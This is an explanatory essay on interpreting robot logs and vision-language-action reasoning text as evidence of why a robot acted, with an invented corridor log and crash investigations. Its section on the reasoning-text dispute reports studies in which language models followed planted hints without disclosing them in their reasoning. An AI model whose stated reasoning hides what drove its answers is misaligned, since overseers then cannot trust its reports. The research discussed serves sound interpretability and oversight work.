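# Reading a robot's internal logs as evidence of its reasoning

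## What a robot's internal log contains

A robot's internal log is a file of short, time-stamped lines that its software writes while it runs. Each line, or log entry, records one thing that some part of the robot perceived, planned or did. Engineers read logs to find faults, accident investigators read them to reconstruct the seconds before a crash, and supervisors read them live. They all want to know why the robot acted as it did, but the engineers who decided what to log often had a narrower purpose, such as checking whether a program had started.

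### From sensors to motors

In the older and still common design, a robot's software consists of separate modules, each with one job. Cameras, laser scanners and wheel sensors produce raw measurements. A perception module turns these into a small set of facts, for instance that a person is standing three metres ahead. A planning module uses those facts and the robot's task to pick a route or a next step, and a motor-control module converts that choice into wheel speeds or joint movements. Roboticists call any program or network that turns what a robot senses into actions a policy. In this design, the modules together form the policy.

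Each module writes its own log lines at the points in its code where a programmer placed logging commands. Many robots pass messages between modules with ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System. ROS 2's *Logging and logger configuration* gives the default form of a line as a severity level, a time, a name and a message. The severity levels, from lowest to highest, are DEBUG, INFO, WARN, ERROR and FATAL. The name normally identifies the module. The programmer writes the wording of the message before the run and leaves gaps for values, which are filled in during the run.

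*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes a TIAGo home robot with a task planner and four skills: moving between rooms, speaking, asking a person for help, and recommending pizza recipes. The robot's records include log lines from the navigation software, the plan as a sequence of skills, and a status for each skill, such as "waiting" or "failed". A single status can cover several steps. For example, the help-seeking skill detects people, approaches one, asks for help, and confirms that the person has helped, using the navigation and speech skills to do so.

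Field logs also include lines that people typed. *Robotic Journaling* (Ho, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) uses the logs of a team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that ran robots through mines, caves and tunnels for a competition. These logs contain software status messages along with operators' commands and remarks, and some of the remarks are guesses. In one note, an operator wrote that a messy map was "maybe" due to the laser scanner's calibration. A reader has to find out who or what wrote a line before deciding what it shows.

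### Robots that run on one network

A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces several modules with a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) write such a policy as π(a | ℓ, o), which means the network assigns probabilities to possible actions a, given an instruction ℓ and an observation o. The robot draws its action from those probabilities. Developers start with a model already trained on internet images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The simplest versions divide each range of movement into bins and treat each bin as a word the model can output. Others add a second, smaller network that generates continuous movements. One of these, π0.5, came out in 2025 and is still a common starting point for new robot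 policies, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026).

When a single neural network handles both perception and planning, the software around it can still record the time, the instruction and the commands sent to the motors. But the network's intermediate results are long lists of numbers. It has no separate step that produces a finished fact for planning to use, so there is no obvious place to log a line such as "person ahead".

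Zawalski and colleagues (2024) introduced embodied chain of thought in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to write text, its reasoning text, before choosing a movement. In an example from Chen and colleagues, where a robot has to move some corn, the reasoning text contains a plan (move to the corn, grasp it, lift it), then the current subtask with a justification (the corn is not grasped yet, so move to it), then the direction of movement. Reasoning text can also include the gripper's position and the outlines of objects in the image.

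VLAs usually have to learn to produce this text from examples. Developers typically get the examples by having other AI models annotate existing recordings of robot movements. The VLA therefore learns to imitate explanations that another model wrote after the movements were recorded, which is some reason for caution in treating the VLA's own explanations as evidence of its reasoning.

The text in a robot's log can be part of the computation that produces its movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a network of 2.9 billion parameters, on simulated tabletop tasks. When the task was to turn on a stove, the network first generated a few sentences that located the stove, the knob and the robot's arm, and included the line "The immediate goal is to rotate the knob." It then produced ten small movements in one go, took in a new image,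 and wrote fresh text for the next ten. The network uses the text as one of its inputs when it computes the movements, so the text is not, as Trinh and colleagues point out, a log written after the fact. Experiments are needed to measure how much the movements depend on it.

Reasoning text is slow to generate. Chen and colleagues measured 1 to 1.2 action predictions a second with conventional embodied chain of thought, against 3.5 or more for a standard VLA. They then tried networks that learn from reasoning text during training but skip it when the robot runs. These kept much of the benefit at about three times the speed, although the version that still generated text performed best on their real-robot tasks. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) takes a similar approach with a much larger dataset. It reports that generating text before every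 action lets early mistakes compound, and its model, ERVLA, generates no reasoning text by default. A robot of this type leaves no reasoning text in its log. An engineer could switch the text on afterwards and rerun the scene, but that text would come from a mode the robot was not using when it acted.

Another design is a hybrid, in which a general language model directs the robot by choosing among skills it has already learned or by writing control code. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes an entry that uses an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks in a 2026 simulated housework competition. A log can record such an agent's calls to its skills much as it records a planner's decisions.

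### An invented log from a corridor

The log below is an invented example from a delivery robot that has separate modules and is moving down a corridor. Later sections refer back to it.

```
12.0 s   PERCEPTION   person 0.62
12.1 s   PLANNER      timeout
12.1 s   PLANNER      hold
14.0 s   PERCEPTION   clear
14.2 s   PLANNER      route B
15.0 s   SUMMARY      stopped for person, rerouted
```

The first column gives the seconds since the run began. The word in capitals names the part of the software that wrote the line, and the rest is the message. This log has no severity levels to mark some lines as more serious than others.

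At 12.0 seconds the perception module reports a person, with a score of 0.62. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the detector favours the label "person"; 0.62 does not necessarily mean that the detector is right 62 times in 100. At 12.1 seconds the planner records a timeout, meaning that it failed to find a route within the time its programmers allowed, and "hold", the command to stay in place. At 14.0 seconds the perception module no longer detects anything in the way, and at 14.2 the planner chooses route B, an alternative path.

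The last line is a summary written later by a separate program that reads the entries above it. It leaves out the timeout, and it uses the word "for", which implies that the planner stopped because of the person. No other entry supports that word. The planner may have stopped because of the person, or it may have stopped only because its programmers had told it to hold whenever it ran out of time. The person may also have made the route harder to compute, in which case both the person and the timeout contributed. The summary gives only the first explanation, so someone who read it alone would have no reason to consider the others. It also doesn't mention a smaller oddity, that the robot took another route after the corridor had cleared.

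The log also has no lines from the motor-control module. "Hold" is a command from the planner, so the log does not show whether the wheels stopped.

### Why the lines are short

Six lines for three seconds is very little compared with what a robot takes in. The collection behind ERVLA has 226.3 million samples from 2,592.5 hours of robot activity, and each sample links camera views to a description and a movement. That is about 24 samples a second. At that rate, the three seconds in the corridor would produce more than 70 samples, each with at least one full image.

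Storage and bandwidth limit what a robot's log contains. By default, ROS 2 sends each log line to a console, a file on disk and a network channel that other programs can read. According to its documentation, turning off the network channel can save significant bandwidth, but outside observers can then no longer follow the log as it is written. ROS 2 also has a setting that discards every message, for software where speed is critical.

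Engineers also filter individual messages. They can log a message only the first time its command runs, or at most once in a set interval, and they can discard everything below a chosen severity. If the corridor robot's programmers had logged the timeout at DEBUG and set the threshold at INFO, the log would omit it, and the remaining five lines would look complete. A robot that suddenly loses power can also lose the last few seconds of entries from its log file, because the usual ROS 2 setup writes ordinary lines to disk every five seconds and writes immediately only for errors. The whole corridor episode was short enough to be lost this way.

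Logs also take time to read. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory team's 151 days of field tests produced 536 pages of logs, which is only three or four pages a day, but outsiders still could not understand them. Ho and colleagues held several meetings with the operators to settle the vocabulary. An "LO front end", for example, is the software that uses laser measurements to track the robot's position. Programs that turn logs into explanations have a milder form of this problem, and Love and colleagues remove repetitive and irrelevant navigation lines before passing the rest to a language model. They nonetheless argue for continuously logging key events from sensing, decision-making and movement, because nobody can list in advance everything that will later need explaining. That seems right to us as a matter of design, though it conflicts with the need to keep logs short.

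### Debugging, investigation and supervision

Engineers commonly use internal logs for debugging. In one stretch of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory log, the operators' three-dimensional display froze and they could not control it. The notes from those minutes list possible causes, including too many unexplored areas on the map, heavy processor load (followed by a question mark), and a map-correction step that was using much of the processor. They also record that a mapping program had crashed on the base station. These notes don't prove what froze the display, but they give an engineer four things to check. The plain-language version that Ho and colleagues print beside the notes mentions the unexplored areas and the processor load but leaves out the crash, so an omission like the missing timeout in the invented log is plausible.

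Accident investigators need exact records. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board recovered data showing that the automated driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Its design did not allow emergency braking solely to make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over.

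Those entries explain more about the car's behavior than about the cause of the death. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone was distracting her, and named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The evidence about the operator came from a camera inside the car and from her phone records. Investigators also cannot always count on having data from the machine. After two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which automates part of the driving, the NTSB (2026) listed the lack of federal requirements for data recording as a safety issue and called for such requirements.

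A remote supervisor can read a robot's messages while the robot is still deciding what to do. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and the investigation remains open. A log of that exchange would correctly record the question and the answer, even though the answer was wrong about the bus. It would not show whether the car would have waited if no reply had come.

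## What must hold for a log entry to show why the robot acted

An engineer who reads "person 0.62" in the corridor log, and "hold" a tenth of a second later, will probably conclude that the robot stopped because of the person. The log contains the entry and the action, but the engineer has supplied the "because". Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

- Origin: the entry comes from the process that chose the action, or feeds into it.
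- Timing: what the entry describes still held when the robot chose the action.
- Meaning: the label stands for the same thing in the module as it does for the reader.
- Dependence: a different value, or different words, at that point in the computation would have led to a different action.
- Completeness: no unlogged factor would change the explanation.

If one of these conditions fails, the entry no longer shows that the robot stopped for the person, though it may well have done so.

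In the corridor example, the "person" entry meets the origin condition if the planner reads the perception module's output and the log line copies that output. The log doesn't record which variables the planner reads, so the engineer has to check the code. The summary line doesn't meet the condition, because a separate program wrote it almost three seconds after the hold.

The perception module reported someone at 12.0, before the planner timed out at 12.1, but the planner may have started its search before that report. The log doesn't record when the search began. If the programmers allowed the planner half a second, it began at about 11.6, and the planner may have been using an earlier picture of the corridor.

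Meaning is uncertain because the planner may ignore any detection that scores below, say, 0.7, in which case it treated "person 0.62" as an empty corridor. Dependence is doubtful because the timeout might have made the planner hold even with nobody there. Completeness is uncertain because the robot may have stopped for a reason that no module recorded, such as someone pressing a stop button.

There is stronger evidence that the timeout was the reason. The planner itself wrote that entry, with the same time stamp as the hold, and if the code contains the rule "on timeout, hold", that rule shows that the hold depended on the timeout. It would not show whether the person had slowed the search.

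### Faithful, plausible, accurate and useful

A log entry is faithful if it correctly describes the computation that produced the action, and accurate if it is true of the world outside the robot. It is plausible if its reader thinks it gives a good reason for the action. It is useful if it helps the reader do a job better, such as finding a fault or deciding when to take over.

Suppose a robot's camera picks up a reflection in a glass door, the perception module labels it "person", and the planner reads that label and brakes. The entry "person" is faithful but inaccurate. It correctly tells an engineer why the robot braked, so the engineer can fix the detector. If someone later changed the entry to "reflection", it would become accurate but hide the cause. An entry can also be accurate but unfaithful. If a person was standing in the corridor but the planner held only because of a timeout,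 an entry that gave "person ahead" as the reason would correctly describe the corridor but misstate why the planner held.

The contrast between faithful and plausible explanations owes most to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which Jacovi and Goldberg adopted existing terms and argued that researchers must evaluate the two properties separately. One of their examples is a program that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. This training makes its text convincing but does not guarantee that the text matches the other model's decision process. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend.

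*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of the same danger in a car. The vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, and the car's reasoning text reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the text will look for the wrong fault. An entry can also be faithful but implausible. A remote supervisor who can see a person on the video feed may dismiss "timeout" as a glitch, even if the timeout was the only reason for the stop.

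Whether a log entry is useful is a separate question from whether it is accurate or plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Conversely, the entry "route B 41.2, route A 41.7" may record exactly why the planner chose route B and still be of no use to a supervisor. "Floor present", logged ten times a second, is also accurate but almost always useless. An accurate entry can also seem wrong to a reader, as when a laser scanner correctly reports an obstacle in what looks like empty air because there is a glass door.

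Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. So an engineer who finds a log entry convincing has learned only that it is plausible. They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree. Any explanation short enough to read loses information, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

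### Where an entry comes from

Engineers can often determine an entry's origin without an experiment, because it depends on how the parts of the software connect. Recorded values are the clearest case. The logging command copies a variable that another module reads, so the log and the module get the same number. But the planner may still act on a different number, for example if it averages the last five detections and the log holds the raw ones.

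Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, offer a checklist for rating a system's explanations. One item is veracity, meaning whether the explanations match the system's actual reasoning. They put most trust in explanations that come directly from the module that made the decision, or from a log of what the system did and the factors it considered. An explanation from a separate stand-in model needs further checks that the stand-in agrees with the model it represents.

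One of the six examples Winikoff and colleagues discuss is a service robot that performs tasks such as serving hot coffee with sugar. Its planner breaks a task into steps, accounts for how long each action lasts, considers alternatives, and logs what it did and why. They judge explanations from this log reliable because the information comes straight from the planner, although developers have to put the explanations together by hand.

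That rating is based on the explanation's origin. Winikoff and colleagues suggest testing veracity by finding two situations where the system behaves differently and checking whether its explanation cites only features that both share. They report no such test for the coffee robot. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim to be interpretable by design needs as much checking as any other. The rating still seems reasonable for a planner that searches through explicit steps, but it covers only the planner. In the scoresheet's taxi example, a learned component picks the goals, a planner works out the steps, and a second learned component carries them out. Winikoff and colleagues suggest marking veracity "High" for the planner and "Not Applicable" for the learned part. A log from this system could show why the taxi took certain steps towards a goal without showing why it had that goal.

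When a VLA writes reasoning text before it moves, the text feeds into the action, but so does the camera image. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write this kind of policy as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

where o is what the robot senses, z is the text and a is the action. The network first draws the text from o, then draws the action from the text and o together. Because o appears in the second factor too, the image can determine the movement whatever the text contains. Foutter and colleagues contrast this with a strict ideal in which the action depends only on the last step of the text, so that everything relevant the robot has seen must pass through the words. Few manipulation robots could work that way, since the words would have to be exact enough to place a gripper.

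*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that driving systems connect text and movement. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with symbols that stand for movements, so the movements follow directly on the words. The two Alpamayo models write one sentence about the cause of a manoeuvre, and a separate component then generates the path using the language network's output. ORION's planner receives a list of numbers that the language network computes for planning, and does not read the words themselves. The words can still affect the movement, but less directly, by changing those numbers.

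*OmniDrive* (2024) presents a framework for driving with language models, trained partly on questions about what would happen if the car did something else. According to Manalu and colleagues, the part of the network that predicts the car's path does not take the reasoning text as input. Editing the text could not have changed the path, so they left OmniDrive out of their experiments.

OmniDrive's text may nonetheless agree with its driving most of the time. Both start from the same camera images, so a pedestrian in view can lead to both a sentence about yielding and a slower path without the sentence affecting the path. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that if a system does not use a chain of thought for its reasoning, any chain of thought that people get from it plays no role in the system. Such text could still be faithful if the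 same internal activity produced both the sentence and the path, but showing that would require measurements inside the network.

A summary written later is the weakest evidence of why the robot acted, because its author has only the log to work from. Anything the summary adds to the log is a guess, such as the implication in "stopped for person, rerouted" that the person was the reason for the stop.

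| Kind of entry | Example | Can its content affect the action? | What the reader still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded value | "person 0.62", if the planner reads it | Yes, through the module that reads the variable | Whether the logged value is the one the module used |
| Reasoning text that feeds the action | AutoVLA, Alpamayo | Yes, but the image also reaches the action directly | Whether different words would change the movement |
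| Text produced beside the action | OmniDrive | No | Whether the same internal activity produced both |
| Later summary | "stopped for person, rerouted" | No | Whether the original entries support each claim |

Log entries from AutoVLA and OmniDrive would look much the same, with a sentence about the road followed by a path. The reader needs the systems' design documents to tell them apart.

### The dispute over reasoning text

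Many researchers treat reasoning text as an explanation of what a model did. To estimate how many, Barez and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument relied on the text being a faithful account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous robots, or 38%, though that percentage is rough because there were so few papers.

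Barez and colleagues argue that this reliance is a mistake unless researchers verify the text separately. Their evidence comes mostly from language models answering questions. In one set of experiments, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually adopted it, but acknowledged it in their reasoning text only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Other researchers recorded errors that a model corrected without saying so. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then continues with the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would have led to a different answer, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text.

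They suggest that the way these networks compute is part of the cause. A network works along many routes at once, but a text can follow only one. Some routes are also redundant. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's text about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Soundness is a poor requirement for a robot log, because an accident investigator wants bad reasoning recorded exactly as it happened. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly.

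Zaman and Srivastava (2025) give the best reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They accept that reasoning text often leaves out planted hints, but argue that an omission may mean the text is incomplete rather than false, because no short text can list every influence on a network. They gave three small language models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of the texts failed the usual test for faithfulness because they did not mention the hint.

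Zaman and Srivastava then tested whether those texts had carried the hint's influence anyway. They gave the model the original question x, without the hint, together with the text c_h that it had written when the hint was present. They compared this with the same question and the model's ordinary text c:

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. With the professor hint, the effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The texts passed on part of the hint's influence without mentioning it, so they affected the answer and were not just added after the model had settled on it.

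The researchers also sampled many texts for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor was close to 0.9. The three small models hardly ever mentioned hints hidden in formatting or metadata, however many texts the researchers drew. A weakness is that the researchers relied on another language model to detect mentions of the hint, and it was often wrong. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of those that existed. Two of the study's other tests gave the same findings on a stricter set of texts that contained no hint words.

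This reply shows that a text isn't unfaithful just because it leaves out an influence, but that is of little help to an investigator. Glare on the camera might lead a robot to write "pass the trolley on the left" without mentioning the glare. A reader who correctly concluded that this text shaped the robot's path would still be wrong about what led the robot to write it. Drawing 16 texts doesn't help much either, since the log holds only the one that the robot wrote at the time.

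Barez and colleagues also discuss another defence, that a model needs its written steps to solve hard problems, so the text must be part of the computation. They take this seriously and suggest judging faithfulness task by task. Many robot movements are probably not hard in this sense, given how well Chen and colleagues' networks performed when they skipped the text. The case against treating reasoning text as an explanation by default looks strong, and Barez and colleagues do not claim more than that. They recommend that people keep using the text for communication and monitoring, and give evidence of faithfulness when they claim it explains a decision.

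### When the text lags behind the action

Besides having the right origin, a text must describe the moment when the robot chose the action, which may be earlier than when it moved. DeepThinkVLA's text may no longer match the scene by the last of the ten movements that follow it, but it was current when the network chose all ten, so the timing premise holds.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, describe a faster way to run embodied chain of thought that breaks this order. They examined 1,110 recorded robot episodes and found that on average only 8.4% of the plan text changed from one time step to the next. Writing the plan afresh each time therefore wastes effort. Their method keeps the text from the previous step and generates every part of the new text, and the new action, in parallel:

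r_i(t) is drawn from P( · | c(t), r_1(t−1), …, r_{i−1}(t−1))

In this formula, c(t) is the current image and instruction, and r_i(t) is the i-th part of the output at step t. The last part is the action. The robot computes each part from the current image and the old versions of the parts before it.

The method returns the new text and the new action together, so an engineer would naturally log them side by side. But the network computed that action from the previous step's text, and the new text can only influence the next action. To satisfy the timing premise, the log would have to pair each action with the text from one step earlier.

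The asynchronous variant of Fast ECoT further weakens the connection between the text and the action. The text takes hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, while an action takes about seven. This variant returns each action as soon as it is ready and refreshes the stored text in the background, so some parts of the text can be older than others. A gripper might already have closed on a banana while the stored subtask is still to reach for it. A log would need a time stamp for each part of the text and a record of which version the network used for each action.

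On simulated tabletop tasks, ordinary embodied chain of thought took about 5.0 seconds a step and succeeded 70.3% of the time on average. The parallel version took 2.2 seconds and succeeded 80.0% of the time, and the asynchronous version took 0.69 seconds and succeeded 77.5% of the time. On a group of tasks that varied the layout of objects, however, the asynchronous version succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 83% for the parallel version, and Duan and colleagues suggest that text lagging behind the action may be the cause. A developer who looked only at speed and success rates would have good reason to adopt the asynchronous version, even though its text is a worse guide to individual actions. Foutter and colleagues similarly distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. They add that text and action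 must agree for the reasoning to be faithful, but that agreement doesn't prove it is.

Duan and colleagues also tried to measure how much the action depends on the text. They stopped the network after the first i parts of its reasoning, forced it to produce an action A_i at once, and compared this with the action A that it chose after the full text:

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

The right-hand side is the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two actions. A large value means the rest of the text would have changed the action considerably, which Duan and colleagues count as higher faithfulness. Over 1,000 steps, the parallel version scored about the same as ordinary embodied chain of thought for most parts of the text. The asynchronous version generally scored lower, which they attribute to the longer time gap between text and action.

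Scores were notably low when the network had written no reasoning, which means the action it produced without any text was already close to its final choice. Duan and colleagues think this is because they built on OpenVLA, a network that had first learned to act without reasoning text. The low scores may be the more important finding for someone reading a log, since they suggest that the text often made little difference to the movement.

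The measure's name, "action faithfulness", overstates what it shows. A high score is evidence that the action depends on the missing text, but that text could still misdescribe what the network is doing. The score can also be high only because interrupting the network mid-reasoning puts it in a situation it rarely met in training, which makes its actions erratic.

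## What short labels leave out

Many different runs of the robot would fit the last line of the corridor log, "stopped for person, rerouted", even if every word in it were right. That is also true of lines that copy a variable exactly.

### Many states, one line

Let s be the robot's full internal state at one moment, meaning every sensor reading, every variable and every number inside its networks. The logging code is a function f that turns s into a line of text, y = f(s). This function is many-to-one, so different states can produce the same line.

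A robot has far more possible internal states than its log has messages. Suppose a simple robot's entire state consists of 20 on-off switches, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible states, and its log has only six possible messages. At least one message must then stand for 174,763 states or more. A real robot's state includes whole camera images, so each message covers far more states.

An engineer who reads "hold" in the log learns only that the robot was in one of the states for which the code writes "hold". Much of what varies among those states, probably including battery level, won't matter to her. But it does matter whether a person was in the corridor, and the code writes "hold" either way.

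Full sentences leave things out too. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that a driving network given ordinary camera input wrote only 258 distinct rationales for 1,181 driving clips. For 36.9% of the clips, the same rationale also appeared with the opposite stopping outcome. A reader who had only one of those rationales could not be sure whether the car was going to stop.

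### Measuring the reader's uncertainty

Suppose a delivery robot has made 100 stops, each with the summary "stopped for person". An engineer uses the full internal data to work out what triggered each one. The person label triggered 70 stops and a planner timeout triggered 20. A wheel-slip guard, which halts the robot when its wheel rotation doesn't match its movement, triggered the other 10.

A second engineer knows the overall proportions but sees only the summaries. Entropy measures how uncertain she is about the trigger of any one stop. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a one-in-two outcome carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight outcome carries 3. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Writing T for the trigger:

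H(T) = 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1)
≈ 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits

That is slightly more than the 1 bit of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Three equally likely triggers would give 1.58 bits. Her best strategy is to guess "person label" every time, and she will be right for 70% of the stops.

Now suppose the summary program keeps one more item, a flag that shows whether a timeout triggered the stop. The uncertainty that remains on average once she has seen the flag is called the conditional entropy. For 20 stops the flag is on, so she knows the trigger and has no uncertainty left. For the other 80 the flag is off, and the trigger was the person label in 70 cases and the wheel-slip guard in 10, which leaves about 0.54 bits:

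H(T | flag) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.54 ≈ 0.43 bits

Her best guess is now right for 90 of the 100 stops: the 20 with the flag and the 70 that the person label triggered. One yes-or-no item per stop has removed more than half of her uncertainty.

A flag for the wheel-slip guard would reduce her uncertainty less, leaving about 0.69 bits and raising the chance that her best guess is right to 80%. But entropy doesn't measure how serious a mistake is, and engineers may care more about some mistakes than others. If a slipping wheel can mean that something is caught under the robot, the wheel-slip flag could be the better one to keep.

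The example also assumes that each stop had a single trigger. If the person slowed the route search until it timed out, the stop would need its own category, and a timeout flag alone would not show that the person contributed to it.

### Why later processing cannot restore what was dropped

Once the summary program has thrown the flag away, no program that works from the summary alone can bring it back. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the log and Z anything computed from Y alone. Then

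I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; Y)

where I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y) is the amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about T.

All 100 stops have the same summary, so a program that reads the summary receives the same input whether a timeout or a person triggered the stop. Its output can differ between stops only through the program's own random choices, which are unrelated to the trigger. With a more detailed log, the same reasoning applies to each group of runs with identical entries.

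A language model could still write a fluent paragraph about every stop. If it attributed every stop to the person, it would be right for 70 of the 100, but it couldn't identify the other 30. Its general knowledge of robots might improve its estimate of the proportions, but wouldn't help it tell one stop from another.

Processing can still make a log easier to use, for example by subtracting time stamps to show how long each step took. But an investigator who wants to learn more about the trigger than the log contains needs another source, such as the robot's code, video or wheel measurements.

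### What usually gets lost

Planners rarely log the options they rejected. The corridor robot's "route B" would look the same whether B beat A by 41.2 to 41.7 or by 41.2 to 90. In the first case, a small error in the map could have reversed the choice, so an engineer should check the map, though she probably doesn't need to in the second. The log entry also doesn't show whether the planner could have chosen to wait for the corridor to clear. If its programmers never gave it that option, a comparison of routes won't explain why it didn't wait.

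Software often discards the confidence score when it reduces a detection to a yes or a no. The corridor log records a score of 0.62 for the person but no score for "clear". If the perception module reports a person whenever the score is above 0.5, "clear" could mean 0.02 or 0.49. In a log without any scores, a detector flicker from 0.51 to 0.49 would look exactly like a person walking away, though the two need different repairs.

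The order and duration of events are also easy to lose. The planner's timeout and its "hold" both carry the time 12.1, so a reader has to rely on the order of the lines or on the code to tell which came first. The person may have left the corridor at 12.3 or at 13.9, depending on how often the perception module writes an entry. Some logs save space by recording a value only when it changes. A reader must then assume that each value lasted until the next entry, and if a line is missing, an outdated value will seem to have persisted. The final summary, "stopped for person, rerouted", gives no durations and would fit a two-second pause as well as a twenty-minute wait.

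Finally, the cause may be one that nobody chose to log. This failure of completeness, described earlier, is the hardest loss to notice because a missing kind of entry leaves no visible gap. Programmers mostly write log messages for faults they have anticipated, so a robot that behaves badly while doing what its designers specified may log no fault at all.

### Ordinary words with technical meanings

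A label can also keep the right information and still mislead a reader who takes it in its everyday sense. If one person tells another to hold, the listener usually assumes there is something to wait for. But the corridor robot's planner could issue "hold" after a timeout in an empty building, so a reader who assumes the robot is waiting for something has added a reason that the command doesn't contain.

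The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe used the label "other" for unknown objects, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software assumed that an "other" object would stay where it was, and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. The label therefore changed what the car did next, though the word suggests a leftover category for things that don't much matter.

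Numbers can cause the same confusion. The robotaxi company Cruise used two severity scales that ran in opposite directions, according to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that Cruise (2024) published in redacted form. On the scale for collisions, a lower number meant a greater risk of injury. On the scale for faults that reduced the car's ability to drive, 1 was a harmless fault and 5 was a total loss of the main automated driving system. Someone who saw a "1" without knowing the scale could not tell how serious the problem was.

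Industry terms can also mislead. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition", the state an automated car tries to reach after a problem, need not have minimal risk. The term refers to a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

### Tempe, March 2018

The cars in the Tempe crash and the October 2023 Cruise crash both ran software made of separate modules, and both companies changed that software afterwards. The crashes still deserve attention because investigators recovered enough data to compare the labels with what the software did in response.

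In Tempe, the Uber car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane as the woman pushed her bicycle across the road from the left. Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the car's sensor data, and investigators used it to draw up a timeline. The table below lists the software's labels for the woman and the paths it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
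| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

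The predicted paths point to a fault in how the car's software predicted movement. Someone with only the labels would see a car that could not recognise a woman with a bicycle, and would try to improve its object recognition instead. The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and started again. At 4.2 seconds it had a new "vehicle" with no history, so it predicted that the vehicle would stand still. By 3.9 seconds the label had lasted long enough to give some history, but the software predicted that the vehicle would follow its lane, and then the label changed again.

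Better recognition might not have solved this. The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still use measured speeds to predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept detecting that person and labelling them as a pedestrian. A label that switched between "pedestrian" and "other" would presumably have caused similar trouble.

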